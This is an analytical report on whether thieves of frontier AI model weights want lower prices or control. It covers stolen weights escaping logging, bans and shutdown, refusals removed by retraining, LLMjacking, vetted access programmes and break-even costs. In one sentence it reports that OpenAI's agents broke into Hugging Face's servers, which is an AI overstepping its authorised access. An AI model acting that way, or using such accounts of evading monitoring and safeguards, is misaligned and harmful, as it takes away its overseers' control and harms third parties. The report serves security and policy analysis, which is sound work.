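# Whether demand for stolen frontier AI weights is driven by price or by control

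## What the question asks and how evidence could answer it

The companies that build the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, mostly sell access to the models and keep them on servers the companies control. A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set during training, which are stored in files that a thief could copy.

One view is that people who steal frontier AI models, meaning those at or near the highest capability of their time, are like people who pirate films. They want the product, find the legal version too expensive or inconvenient, and stop stealing once a decent subscription is available. The rival view is that anyone who goes to the trouble of stealing such a model wants control that no subscription offers. They want to use the model unobserved, alter it, and keep it whatever the developer later decides. Cheap and easy access would work as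 a security measure if the first view is right, but would do very little to prevent theft if the second is.

### Why a copied file runs without its developer

CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes weights as "billions of numerical parameters". Training, the expensive part, adjusts them until they hold the model's knowledge. RAND (2024), an American research organisation that studied how to protect weights, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

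Running the finished model is a separate process called inference. A program cuts the user's text into short pieces and turns them into numbers. It then uses the weights in a long series of calculations to produce a probability for each possible next piece. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. The weights stay the same throughout, and the calculations don't depend on who owns the computer.

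Most users don't have the model's weights. They use an app or an API, which sends their requests to the developer's servers and returns the answers. Because the model runs on those servers, the developer can charge for each request, monitor traffic, refuse tasks and close accounts. This report uses "legal access" to mean this kind of use, which the developer sells or grants under its own terms and monitoring. Some developers instead publish their weights, known as open weights, for anyone to download, run and modify.

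Someone who steals a model's weights is in roughly the same position as someone who downloads open weights, except that the developer never agreed to it. RAND listed only two other things the thief needs: computing power for inference and the architecture, which is the plan of how the numbers fit together. RAND considered the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights because it is a small amount of information that many engineers must know. An attacker might even infer it from the structure of the weights. With the computing power and the architecture, the thief can run the model as it runs for paying customers, and the developer cannot charge for its use, log it, ban the user or switch the model off. The stolen model still has the refusals it learned in training, but the thief can remove them by further training.

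Distillation and "LLMjacking" are related to weight theft, but neither transfers the original weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes this as unable to reproduce a leading model's full capabilities. In LLMjacking, criminals hijack someone else's paid access to a model, and the victim is billed for their use. Both practices offer clues about what people want from a model they have no right to use.

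### Price, control and denial

In the piracy model, some people take an illicit copy because the legal one costs too much, is released late where they live, or comes with tiresome conditions. They don't prefer the illicit copy for its own sake, so they switch when a legal service removes the obstacle. Applied to AI, the model predicts that demand for stolen weights will fall as legal access gets cheaper and easier. Demand that behaves this way is price-driven, where "price" covers inconvenience as well as money.

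Control-driven demand is demand for unmonitored use, freedom to modify the model or independence from the developer, which ordinary legal access cannot provide at any price. Legitimate users can have such demand too. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026, Hugging Face wanted AI help with the investigation. CBS News reported that safeguards on Anthropic's closed models wrongly flagged the company's reverse engineering as an attempted attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead. A lower price for the closed models would not have removed the block.

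Both motives appeared in research on machine learning security before there was much concern about theft from frontier laboratories. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023), a survey that first circulated in 2022, reviewed more than 100 papers on "model stealing" and defences against it. In most of these attacks, the attacker does not copy a file but sends a model many queries, records the answers and trains a substitute that behaves in much the same way. Price is a motive because, in the market the survey describes, providers charge by the query, and a good substitute frees its owner from fees and query limits. The survey also mentions work in which an attacker who can see only a model's inputs and outputs builds a substitute whose internals he can inspect, then uses it to design inputs that fool the original. Free queries would not remove this attacker's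 reason for building a substitute, and would make it easier to build.

The survey lists what researchers showed to be possible, mostly on models far smaller than today's. It therefore supports the distinction between the motives but cannot show how common each is among real thieves.

Denied demand comes from users who would accept the developer's price and monitoring but whom a developer or government does not allow to buy. It is therefore neither price-driven nor control-driven. Nationality is the familiar reason for refusal, but there are others. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. A reputable security firm that was not selected cannot get the model, even if it would pay and accept monitoring.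 Restrictions can also come from China, whose Ministry of Commerce proposed draft rules in October 2026 under which "world-leading" language models could face restrictions on deployment abroad.

Denied demand, which comes from companies that are not allowed to buy access, is easy to mistake for demand for control, because halving the subscription price would not change what either kind of company does. Counting barred companies under control would overstate how many takers want to escape oversight. Counting them under price would also be wrong, because a discount doesn't help a company that the provider will not serve. Denied demand may also turn into demand for control. A company that has lost access once, or expects to lose it, can start to value independence for its own sake, and being allowed to buy may no longer change its mind.

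### The substitution test

The test for sorting these cases is whether the taker would give up the stolen copy if offered cheap, convenient access to the same model under the developer's normal terms, including monitoring and safeguards. If the offer were for a different model, the answer would reflect a difference in quality. A taker who subscribes but also keeps the file doesn't count as giving it up, because they haven't substituted one for the other.

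A little algebra shows what the answer depends on. Take somebody who will use the model one way or the other. Let *L* be the worth of legal access to that person before any costs, and *p* its price, inconvenience included. Let *K* be the extra worth of holding the weights, which is to say the value of control, and *C* the full cost of obtaining and running the copy, including hardware, staff and the risk of punishment. The copy wins when

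*L* + *K* − *C* > *L* − *p*, which simplifies to *K* > *C* − *p*.

If the legal price fell to zero, takers whose *K* is greater than *C* would still keep the copy, so their demand is control-driven. Takers with *K* above *C* − *p* but no higher than *C* would switch, so their demand is price-driven. This range of *K* is exactly *p* wide.

This partly explains why films may be a poor guide. Pirating a film costs almost nothing, so *C* is near zero and even a modest subscription fee can give many people who don't care about control a reason to pirate. A frontier model takes up terabytes of storage, by RAND's 2024 account, and needs serious hardware. Suppose legal access (*K*) costs a user $1,000 a year and the copy (*C*) costs $50,000 a year, both invented figures. Price is then decisive only for people who value control at between $49,000 and $50,000, and there can't be many of them. Price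 could matter more for a very heavy user, because a company whose API bill exceeds the whole cost of the copy has a reason to take the weights even if it puts no value on control. The argument therefore depends on the actual values of *K* and *C* for each kind of taker.

A hypothetical student runs a leaked model on rented machines because she cannot afford the official subscription. The developer then introduces a free student plan with the same model. If she deletes her copy, which is slow and a nuisance to maintain, her demand was driven by price. If she keeps it because the official version refuses to help with the violent novel she is writing, her demand is driven by control, even though she still has no money. The test classifies people by how they respond to the free offer, and their occupation or bank balance is only a hint.

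An engineering company in a barred country might use stolen weights to write software. Lower prices would not change its behavior, because it cannot open an account. If it were allowed to buy access on the same terms as everyone else, and it then subscribed and destroyed its copy, its demand would count as denied demand. If it subscribed but kept its copy in case the permission was withdrawn the next year, it would be keeping the weights for independence, and it would fail the test even if its daily use of the model was lawful.

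The last taker is an intelligence service that wants help planning operations. Its questions would reveal its targets, and through an API every question would go to a foreign company's servers. It might well open an ordinary account under a false name for harmless work. Because it would still use the stolen copy for the rest even if API access were free, its demand is control-driven.

We can't trust a real thief to answer the question truthfully. For real thieves, the test is therefore a way to interpret indirect evidence, and there is little direct evidence to compare it with.

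### How many thefts the record contains

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with contributions from over 100 experts, found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. Two years earlier, RAND had counted one leak, and possibly a second, of a model that was among the strongest at the time, with no way to recall the copies. A footnote identifies the leaks by citing press reports about Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral.

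Both statements can be true, because a leak and a theft are different events. In each of RAND's cases, the developer had already given copies to outsiders, and the file then spread to the public internet. This broke the developer's terms, but nobody had to break into its systems. A real theft could also easily fail the two conditions set by Bengio and colleagues, because a developer may discover a loss and not disclose it, or outsiders may suspect a loss that nobody confirms. That leaves no confirmed theft of frontier weights and one or two leaks. The leaks are weak evidence about thieves, because the people who downloaded those files took little of the risk that a thief takes.

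One incident reported in the press in October and November 2026 comes near to a theft of frontier weights. Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for other businesses, suffered two breaches in October. In the earlier one, intruders reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" for a limited set of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). The Chinese technology reporter 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, describes the models more exactly as unfinished model weights. Outsiders therefore seem to have reached weights of some kind. But the reports don't name the customers or indicate that any of the weights belonged to a leading laboratory's frontier model, and a customer's unfinished weights are far less than a finished model on the scale of GPT or Claude.

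In a separate incident, OpenAI staff found a recording device in one of the company's meeting rooms. OpenAI had no indication at that stage that the employee under suspicion had illicitly accessed model weights, source code or customer data, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a report by the American outlet Vox. This is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only what OpenAI had examined by then. Neither incident is a confirmed theft of a leading developer's weights, so neither changes the count given by Bengio and colleagues.

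### What can stand in for a theft that nobody saw

Because there are so few cases, evidence about motive has to come from what people do when they cannot get, or do not try to get, the weights of a leading closed model.

The substitutes they choose are the most promising source of evidence. Ding and Anderson report that open-weight systems attract hackers because hackers can run them locally and configure them, and researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that attackers had used a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek against organisations in 14 countries. Choosing an open model could reflect a preference for control or for a lower price, since open models also tend to be cheaper than closed ones. Cases in which somebody pays more, or accepts a weaker model, to have it on their own machines are more informative, because what they give up puts a lower bound on *K*.

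Stated motives are unreliable evidence, though they are easy to collect. Intelligence services do not explain their motives, and criminals have good reason to lie about theirs. The public usually gets a victim's or a security company's opinion of what the intruder wanted. These opinions are stronger evidence when they are based on what investigators saw the intruder do.

Prices can help answer the question if they are the prices that users of illicit access pay. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) relays figures on hijacked corporate AI accounts from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Fraudulent charges exceeded $100,000 in a single day and reached up to $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off access. These are the victims' bills, so they show that illicit use is heavy but not what the eventual users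 paid for it. If resold access sells for less than the official rate, buyers probably want to save money. If it sells for more, they are buying something the developer does not sell them, which could be anonymity or simply access they cannot get officially.

What takers do after a theft is better evidence than what anyone says about them. According to 杨, the Fireworks intruders wanted tokens, the digital keys to a paid AI service, to resell through illicit gateways. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* likewise treats hijacked access as the aim and the personal data taken in the breach as a bonus. The Fireworks group had some weights within reach, but its business was selling access. This is only one case, and the weights were unfinished, so it is too little to conclude that criminals in general have no interest in weights. Resale also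 hides the end customer's motive, which is the one that matters. The reseller wants money, but the customer may want a low price or may want to leave no trace.

Hijacking an AI model can serve both motives, saving money and gaining control. Symantec, a security company, set up a decoy AI server and caught an attack tool that hijacks exposed models and uses them to plan break-ins. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* (Help Net Security, 2026) explains that using a stranger's server or a stolen key lets the operators shift the cost to the victim, stay anonymous and avoid account bans. Some of the targets were models that companies host themselves. Criminals who wanted only control could download an open model and run it on their own machines, so the hijacking suggests that the operators also care about the cost of computing. They had to get around commercial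 models' refusals, so hijacked access gave them anonymity but not control of the model. To separate the two motives, we would need to see what the operators did with free accounts in their own names, which they probably would not open.

All of this evidence depends on which thefts become public. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft tends to come to light through what the thief does next. Someone who posts the weights online or sells them is more likely to be noticed than an intelligence service that runs them in a closed building. Suppose there are twenty thefts, ten of each kind, and eight of the first kind become public but only one of the second. The public record would contain nine thefts, eight of them by people who posted or sold the weights, and a reader would conclude that secretive thieves are rare even though they committed half the thefts.

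On the same invented odds, five quiet thefts would leave no public trace about 59 per cent of the time (0.9 to the fifth power), while five noisy thefts would leave none about three times in ten thousand. An empty record is therefore fairly good evidence that nobody has been publishing or openly selling the stolen weights of leading closed models, but poor evidence that no state holds a set. Noisy thefts may be absent because hobbyists and small-time criminals don't want the weights much, or because they want them badly but lack the skill to get in. A count of thefts reflects both desire and ability, and only desire bears on whether cheaper access would help.

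The specialist literature gives more prominence to states. RAND included high-priority nation-state operations among the threats it studied because it was asking what strong security would require, and defenders are right to plan for the worst opponent. Such work shows what a state could do and why it might try, but it doesn't measure who wants the weights, so the prominence of states in it should not be taken as a measure of their share of demand.

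## What stolen weights provide that legal access does not

Toner (2026) explained in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* why specialists generally rank weights first among the things an AI company must protect. A thief who gets the file has the model's capabilities without the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it. The thief can also modify the model and build on it. Toner runs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023.

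Her first reason applies mainly to rival developers. A paying customer also gets the capabilities without paying to train the model, so someone who only wants to use it would want stolen weights for something the customer doesn't get. There are eight possible advantages, and developers already sell some of them, at least in part.

### Logs, bans and refusals

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs of API use, which may include prompts and responses, for up to 30 days. Someone running stolen weights leaves no such logs, but loses some of that cover by selling access to others. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee points out that a developer could train a model to respond to a secret passphrase, then try the passphrase on any service it suspected of running a stolen copy.

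Developers sell limited privacy. OpenAI offers approved API customers "zero data retention", which means it does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing a request, though it still runs automated checks. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across many related requests while the customer's text stays in storage the customer controls. OpenAI would receive only a signal naming the type of activity, which it could use to decide whether to act against the account. OpenAI may also withdraw zero retention from a customer for particular models after written notice.

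Anthropic started from a stricter position, keeping prompts and answers for at least 30 days by default for its most capable models, which are listed in *Covered Models*. As of November 2026, eligible businesses could temporarily use some of these models without retention, until Anthropic introduced a scheme that lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic can withdraw this arrangement, and its automated filters apply to all traffic regardless. Cloud resellers have to accommodate such rules. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has a setting that stores nothing and shares nothing with the model's developer, but it offers certain models only under a setting that allows storage and sharing.

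*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* distinguishes a promise that employees cannot see a customer's data from a promise that the company's systems cannot see it, because software has to read the data to scan it. Developers offer the first kind of privacy but, for their strongest models, not the second. The article also reports that many businesses declined to use Anthropic's Fable 5 under the 30-day rule. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, declined to run its verified tests on the model because doing so would have exposed its private questions. These organisations gave up a leading model over logging, and nobody suspects them of wanting to steal it. Wanting privacy is therefore a poor sign of bad intent, but these refusals are good evidence that some users value privacy more than the best available model.

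Developers would find it harder to sell freedom from bans. A developer could offer warnings, appeals or narrower grounds for suspension, but it could hardly promise to keep serving a customer whatever the customer did, because it then could not enforce its usage rules against that customer.

A thief can train away a model's refusals, as Sella Nevo, the lead author of RAND's study, told Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Developers don't sell that ability, but they do sell access with looser safeguards to customers they have vetted. OpenAI and Anthropic both run programmes like this for cybersecurity, where defenders often need help with the same techniques that attackers use.

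An organisation that applies to OpenAI's programme describes itself and its planned work, and the applicant shows a government identity document. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* set out three levels as of June 2026:

- the ordinary GPT-5.5, with standard safeguards;
- the same model with more precise safeguards for verified defenders, who might use it to analyse malware or check software fixes;
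- GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for specialised work such as authorised attempts to break into a client's systems.

Even approved users meet some refusals. They may test only systems they own or have permission to test, and they may not resell the access. Approval does not include zero data retention, and signing a commercial contract does not guarantee access to the Cyber version. Under the programme's terms, OpenAI can suspend a customer at its sole discretion without a refund. A separate version for governments rules out offensive operations, so even a state agency that OpenAI had approved could not get help breaking into foreign networks this way.

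Anthropic's equivalent is the Cyber Verification Program. On 6 October 2026 the company replaced the program's single level of access with three tiers, which cover its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models and are open to applicants on paid plans. Professionals who qualify face less blocking from the filters that can interrupt work such as malware analysis. An earlier version of the rules, from July, required participants to keep data retention on.

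These programmes would suit a company in Hugging Face's position, whose investigation of a break-in ran into Anthropic's safeguards. In exchange for a model that refuses less, the customer tells the developer more about who is using it and why. That is reasonable for a security firm but defeats the purpose for a criminal, who could use a stolen copy without refusals or identification.

### Changing the model and looking inside it

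Customers can already buy some fine-tuning, which is further training to change how a model behaves. On OpenAI's API, a customer supplies examples and gets a model adjusted to them, but the adjusted model stays on OpenAI's servers. Zero data retention doesn't cover fine-tuning jobs. OpenAI also forbids customers to develop models that compete with its own or to bypass its safety measures. A bank can therefore buy fine-tuning that makes a model write in its house style, but a laboratory can't buy the right to use somebody else's frontier model as the starting point for its own. Toner had that use in mind when she said a thief could build on the model.

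Someone with the weights can inspect a model's internal computation, while an API customer sees only its inputs and outputs. They can read the numbers the model computes as it produces an answer, trace which of them influence the result, and alter them to see what changes. Safety researchers do this to find out why a model behaves as it does. It would also help an attacker who wanted to fool the original model, and who could practise on the copy for months without sending the developer any suspicious requests.

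A developer could sell some kinds of inspection without handing over the weights. Toner describes auditors who check sensitive information inside an AI company's offices under a non-disclosure agreement. She is discussing checks of safety claims, but researchers who wanted to study a model's internals could work the same way. That would suit a university group, but not anyone who wanted to keep the findings from the developer.

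### Offline use, permanence and early access

Some organisations, including military and intelligence bodies, run networks with no connection to the internet. These networks can't reach an ordinary API, but a copy of the weights can run on any suitable machine inside them. Developers can meet this need lawfully through on-premises deployment, where they license a closed model to run at the customer's site.

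Google Cloud announced in 2025 that it would bring its Gemini models to customers' own data centres through Google Distributed Cloud, which can run connected to the internet or cut off from it ("air-gapped"). The *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped Service Specific Terms* allow customers to reach the generative models only through an API that Google provides at the site. They prohibit customers from downloading any part of a model and limit the models to installations that Google operates.

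So a customer can host the weights in its own building without having free access to them. The customer must restrict access to the equipment, report any breach, and delete Google's models when the contract ends. Google can suspend use if it suspects that a customer has tried to extract a model or has built a competing product. An air gap keeps prompts off Google's servers, and Google promises not to train on customer data without permission. But a customer whose supplier operates the installation does not have sole control of the model. Without a network link, Google would presumably have to enforce a suspension through the people who run the machines.

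Google is less restrictive about safety filters and fine-tuning. Customers can switch off the filters on services that permit it, but they are then responsible for the output. A customer who fine-tunes a Google model gets sole use of the result, although Google owns it.

Cirrascale, an American cloud company, sells a smaller version of the same offer to public bodies and companies that must keep their data on their own premises. *Google's Gemini can now run on a single air-gapped server* (2026) describes a Dell-made machine with eight Nvidia processors that loses the model when it is unplugged, so a customer who took the machine would not have the model. Both offers use Gemini, so they are evidence only of what Google will do. Other developers may be less willing to let their weights leave their own data centres.

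Permanence is separate from offline use, because a customer can have one without the other. A stolen file will behave next year as it does today, and its holder faces no increase in licence fees. Legal customers face changes they didn't ask for. OpenAI shut down its Videos API in September 2026, for example, and customers who run Google's air-gapped software themselves must install each new release within 30 days of notice, even though their systems are offline. A developer can offer a fixed price and agree to keep an old version running for some years, but it can't guarantee that its own government won't interrupt access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page records that the company restored an earlier Mythos model to a set of US organisations only after the government approved.

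The last advantage of theft is access to a model before its release. AI companies use new models internally before they sell them, so a thief could get a model that no subscriber can buy. Banerjee thinks the value of such a model depends on whether it speeds up AI research. He imagines an internal model that makes research five times as fast, which a lagging country could steal and use in its own AI programme. Without such a speedup, he thinks the model might be much less worth stealing.

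A developer can sell early access to a few customers, as Anthropic did when it gave roughly 50 partners its Mythos Preview model. It cannot sell everyone a head start, because a head start is valuable only while others lack it. The substitution test is also hard to apply here, since an unreleased model is not yet offered on normal terms. A thief who deletes the copy on release day probably wanted the months of access before release.

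### What the file leaves out

Weights are the result of training and contain no instructions for repeating it. Banerjee argues that an attacker who stole them would learn the model's architecture but little else about how the developer made it. He allows that some of the developer's methods might have ended up in the weights if the developer had trained the model on internal documents, or if the model kept learning while in use. The attacker could then get those methods out by asking the model questions.

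A reader who commented on the essay doubted the exception and thought the general claim too strong. The reader wrote that today's frontier models can't explain all the techniques used to train them, and that the relevant documents are probably not in the training data. Even a copy taken before the final stages of training might not reveal those techniques. But the weights might reveal more about the design than Banerjee implied, depending on how the developer saved them. A bare list of numbers is hard to interpret, while a file that stores the model as a working software object could make the structure plain. The reader added that an attacker might work out some of the training data from the weights.

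This exchange between a self-described hasty essay and a comment can't settle much, but the two writers mostly agree. Both expect the weights to reveal something about the architecture, and neither expects them to reveal the training recipe, meaning the sequence of steps and the practical know-how that produced the model. Nevo is more cautious about architecture, which he says an attacker can't always fully infer from the weights. Banerjee also notes that anyone able to steal a company's weights would probably have taken many of its research secrets too, so a thief may learn more than the weights alone reveal.

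Someone who mainly wants to know how a model was made has easier ways to find out than stealing its weights. Toner observes that such a secret may fit in one or a few sentences of an internal message, and that researchers carry secrets in their heads when they change jobs. The thefts she lists were all of information that weights don't contain. In 2023 an attacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and took information about how the company develops its technology. Linwei Ding, who was convicted in January 2026, took confidential files from Google, many of them about its AI chips. In April 2026 hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American AI companies.

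Thieves may have taken what they could reach, so we can't infer that they prefer these things to weights. But file size alone doesn't explain the pattern, because Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, about as much data as the Mercor hackers took.

A thief who escapes forced updates also misses the developer's later improvements, including corrections and new models. How much this matters depends on the thief's purpose. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the loss would matter to a country competing for economic advantage, though the theft might still put it years ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Someone who wanted to do one terrible thing, and had a model capable of helping, would not care that a better one came out a few months later.

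Finally, the thief also has to supply the software that runs the model. For a large model, that software splits the calculations across many chips and handles requests from many users. The search tools and other services that developers build around a model are also separate from the weights. Nevo regards these needs as small compared with the effort of producing the weights. That comparison suits a state that would otherwise have to train its own model, but the needs would seem much larger to a user who could get a subscription instead.

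### Five ways to get a model

The table compares five ways of obtaining a capable model. The entries for vetted access are based on OpenAI's and Anthropic's cybersecurity programmes, and those for on-premises deployment on Google's terms for air-gapped deployment.

| What the user wants | Ordinary API | Vetted access | On-premises closed model | Open weights | Stolen weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
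| No logging of requests | Partly: some customers avoid retention, but automated checks continue | Less than on the ordinary API, because the user must identify himself | Mostly: prompts stay on site, but the developer operates the system | Yes | Yes |
| No account bans | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Removable safeguards | No | Partly, for approved work | Some filters, where the service permits | Yes | Yes |
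| Fine-tuning and further building | Partly, but no competing models | As on the ordinary API | Partly, but no competing models | Yes, within the licence | Yes |
| Inspection of internals | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Use on isolated networks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No cut-off, price rise or forced change | At most for the length of a contract | No | At most for the length of a contract | Yes | Yes |
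| A model not yet released | No | Sometimes | No | No | Yes, if the thief can reach it |

The last two columns are almost the same. Anyone can legally get nearly every kind of control over a model by downloading open weights. Stealing a frontier model adds control over a better model, and possibly an unreleased one. Someone who wants control but is satisfied with an open model's abilities has no reason to steal. The incentive to steal therefore depends on the gap in quality between open and closed models, and it weakens as that gap narrows.

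The middle columns show that "control" is a name for several wants, and that developers already sell some of them. The earlier algebra can take this into account. A taker keeps the copy when *K*, the value of control, exceeds *C* − *p*, the cost of the copy minus the price of legal access. Suppose a special legal offer supplies part of that control, worth *S* to the taker. The copy then wins only if

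*K* − *S* > *C* − *p*,

where *p* is now the price of the special offer.

An invented example shows how a lawful product can win over a taker when no discount on the ordinary service would. An engineering company would pay $40,000 a year for offline use, $20,000 to keep its designs off a developer's servers and $5,000 for permanence, which makes its *K* $65,000. If a stolen copy costs $50,000 a year to obtain and run, the company would prefer the copy even to a free API, so its demand is control-driven by the substitution test. A developer then offers a $30,000 on-site licence that works offline and keeps the designs off its servers, which makes *S* $60,000. The company takes the licence because it costs $20,000 less than the stolen copy and lacks only the permanence, which the company values at $5,000.

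It is more useful to ask which kinds of control a taker needs, and whether anyone sells them in the right combination, than to ask whether demand comes from price or from control. The latter question would group this company with a criminal gang, though only the company has a lawful alternative worth buying. The combination matters because the values of different kinds of control don't always add up as they do for the company. A gang that needs both a compliant model and anonymity gets nothing from a vetted programme that relaxes refusals but checks users' identities, so its *S* is zero even if the developer makes the programme free.

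## What running a stolen model costs compared with buying access

Someone who steals a model to save money avoids the developer's per-request fees, but pays once to take the weights and get them working and then keeps paying for the machines that run them.

Developers charge by the token. Tokens in this sense are the short pieces into which a model cuts text (the digital keys mentioned earlier are something else), and by RAND's reckoning about three words make four tokens. Let *p* be the legal price of a million tokens, *c* the thief's own cost of running a million tokens through the model, and *F* the fixed cost of the theft and the set-up. In the earlier algebra *p* stood for everything a taker paid for legal access, whereas here it is a rate. A taker who puts no value on control and uses *N* million tokens saves money only if

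*F* + *cN* < *pN*, which simplifies to *N* > *F*/(*p* − *c*).

The thief saves *p* − *c* on each million tokens, and the theft pays for itself once those savings add up to *F*. If *c* is as high as *p*, the thief never recovers *F*, however much they use the model.

### What a million tokens costs the thief

The running cost depends on the hourly price of a chip (*h*), the number of tokens it handles per second when working (*T*), and the share of the time it is actually working (*u*):

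*c* = 1,000,000 × *h* / (3,600 × *T* × *u*).

*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) put the median rent for the newest generation of chips at $5.45 an hour in November 2026. Throughput is harder to estimate because it depends on the model's size and design, which the leading developers don't disclose. This estimate assumes 1,000 tokens per second per chip, counting both input and output. A chip in constant use then handles 3.6 million tokens an hour, at $1.51 per million. If it is busy half the time, the cost doubles to $3.03. That is roughly in line with RAND's 2024 estimate of less than $5 per million, but at half the assumed throughput, a chip busy half the time would cost about $6 per million.

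Hardware rents vary a good deal. The consultancy IntuitionLabs compiled prices in September 2026 and found that the biggest cloud companies charged between $6.88 and $14.24 an hour, which on the same assumptions gives a *c* of $3.80 to $7.90. The investor Tunguz reported that the hourly rent of one leading chip, Nvidia's B200, rose from $2.31 to $4.95 in six weeks in the spring of 2026, which by itself would have more than doubled a thief's running cost. Owning the hardware can be much cheaper. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $2.60 to $2.90 per hour of actual use for a rack that is busy 80 to 90 per cent of the time, or less than a dollar per million tokens. But the rack costs about $5.7 million to deploy, so the low rate depends on years of steady use.

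Idle time adds the most to the cost of running a stolen model. At $5.45 an hour, a thief whose chips are busy less than about 19 per cent of the time pays more than $8 per million tokens, which is roughly what Anthropic charges for a leading model. GMI Cloud, which rents out chips, also warns its customers that irregular traffic leaves hardware idle and raises its real cost.

A small user can't avoid this by renting one chip, because the weights take up several terabytes and have to be spread over many chips. If the smallest workable installation is 32 chips, it costs about $4,200 a day, even when idle. An office that used 100 million tokens a day would pay about $42 per million, compared with the developer's price of $8. It would have to use more than 520 million tokens a day to match the developer's price, even if the weights had cost nothing to steal.

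Renting chips only when there is work to do would lower the cost of a big job done in one go, but the chips may be hard to get. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, from the spring of 2026, compared renting a cluster to "trying to buy drugs". A thief also has to find a provider who won't ask what the cluster is for.

### A worked example

Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* lists the model at $4 per million input tokens, which the customer sends, and $20 per million output tokens, which the model writes. With three input tokens for every output token, the blended price is $8 per million tokens.

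If *F* is $10 million and *c* is $3, the thief saves $5 on each million tokens and breaks even at 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words. Both figures are assumptions, and the first is little better than a guess, since no such theft is known to have happened and no cost has been published. If the stolen model stays ahead of the free alternatives for four months, the thief must use about 17 billion tokens a day to break even in that time, which would keep some 390 of the assumed chips busy half the time.

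Buying two trillion tokens at $8 per million would cost $16 million, or about $133,000 a day for four months. Only someone who would otherwise spend more than that on the model has a financial reason to steal it, and a customer of that size could probably negotiate a discount.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The table holds *p* at $8 and gives the break-even volume in trillions of tokens. The figures in brackets give that volume in billions of tokens per day, spread over four months.

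| Fixed cost | *c* = $1 | *c* = $3 | *c* = $6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *F* = $1 million | 0.14 (1.2) | 0.2 (1.7) | 0.5 (4.2) |
| *F* = $10 million | 1.4 (12) | 2 (17) | 5 (42) |
| *F* = $100 million | 14 (119) | 20 (167) | 50 (417) |

If theft costs only $1 million and the thief runs the machines at $1 per million tokens, stealing breaks even for someone who would otherwise spend about $9,500 a day on legal access. A busy software company could plausibly spend that much, so price is a conceivable motive. But the theft must be cheap and the hardware well used, and people who find a subscription expensive are unlikely to keep hardware busy. Someone who downloads weights that another person has stolen and posted pays almost nothing towards *F*, but still has to keep the machines busy.

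The $8 blend also overstates the price of one kind of heavy use. Software agents that work on a task for hours repeatedly send the model much of the same text, and Anthropic charges only $0.20 per million tokens for rereading text it has already processed. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in July 2026, shows the effect of this discount. A 100-million-token run in which Anthropic's Opus 4.5 or 4.6 attacked simulated computer networks cost about $85, or 85 cents per million. If the thief's running cost fell in the same proportion, to about 32 cents, break-even would rise to about 19 trillion tokens. The bill for buying that many tokens legally would still be $16 million, because it equals *F*/(1 − *c*/*p*) and the ratio *c*/*p* would be unchanged. However many tokens an agent uses, the thief would therefore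 break even only once buying them would have cost $16 million.

### Cheap open models and a shrinking lead

The thief could also use an open-weight model instead of stealing Opus. In AISI's test the same run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, or 54 per cent of the Opus figure. Applying this ratio to the $8 blended price gives an alternative price of about $4.33, which raises the break-even volume from 2 trillion tokens to about 7.5 trillion. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, another open model, a run cost $1.19, equivalent to a blended price of 11 cents. That is below the thief's running cost of $3, so stealing Opus would cost more than using DeepSeek at any volume.

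These comparisons slightly favor the open models, because a run that costs less may also accomplish less. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far through the simulated attack as the older Opus models did. AISI therefore also compared costs on tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, and the open models were still cheaper. GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task compared with $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

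Anyone able to run stolen weights could also run open ones on the same machines and avoid *F* altogether. For someone who only wants to save money, the theft is therefore worth its cost only if the stolen model is sufficiently better than the open ones. For some work, the improvement may be small. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judged two open models, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. On cybersecurity, however, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) thought the earlier GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open model at its release but still significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

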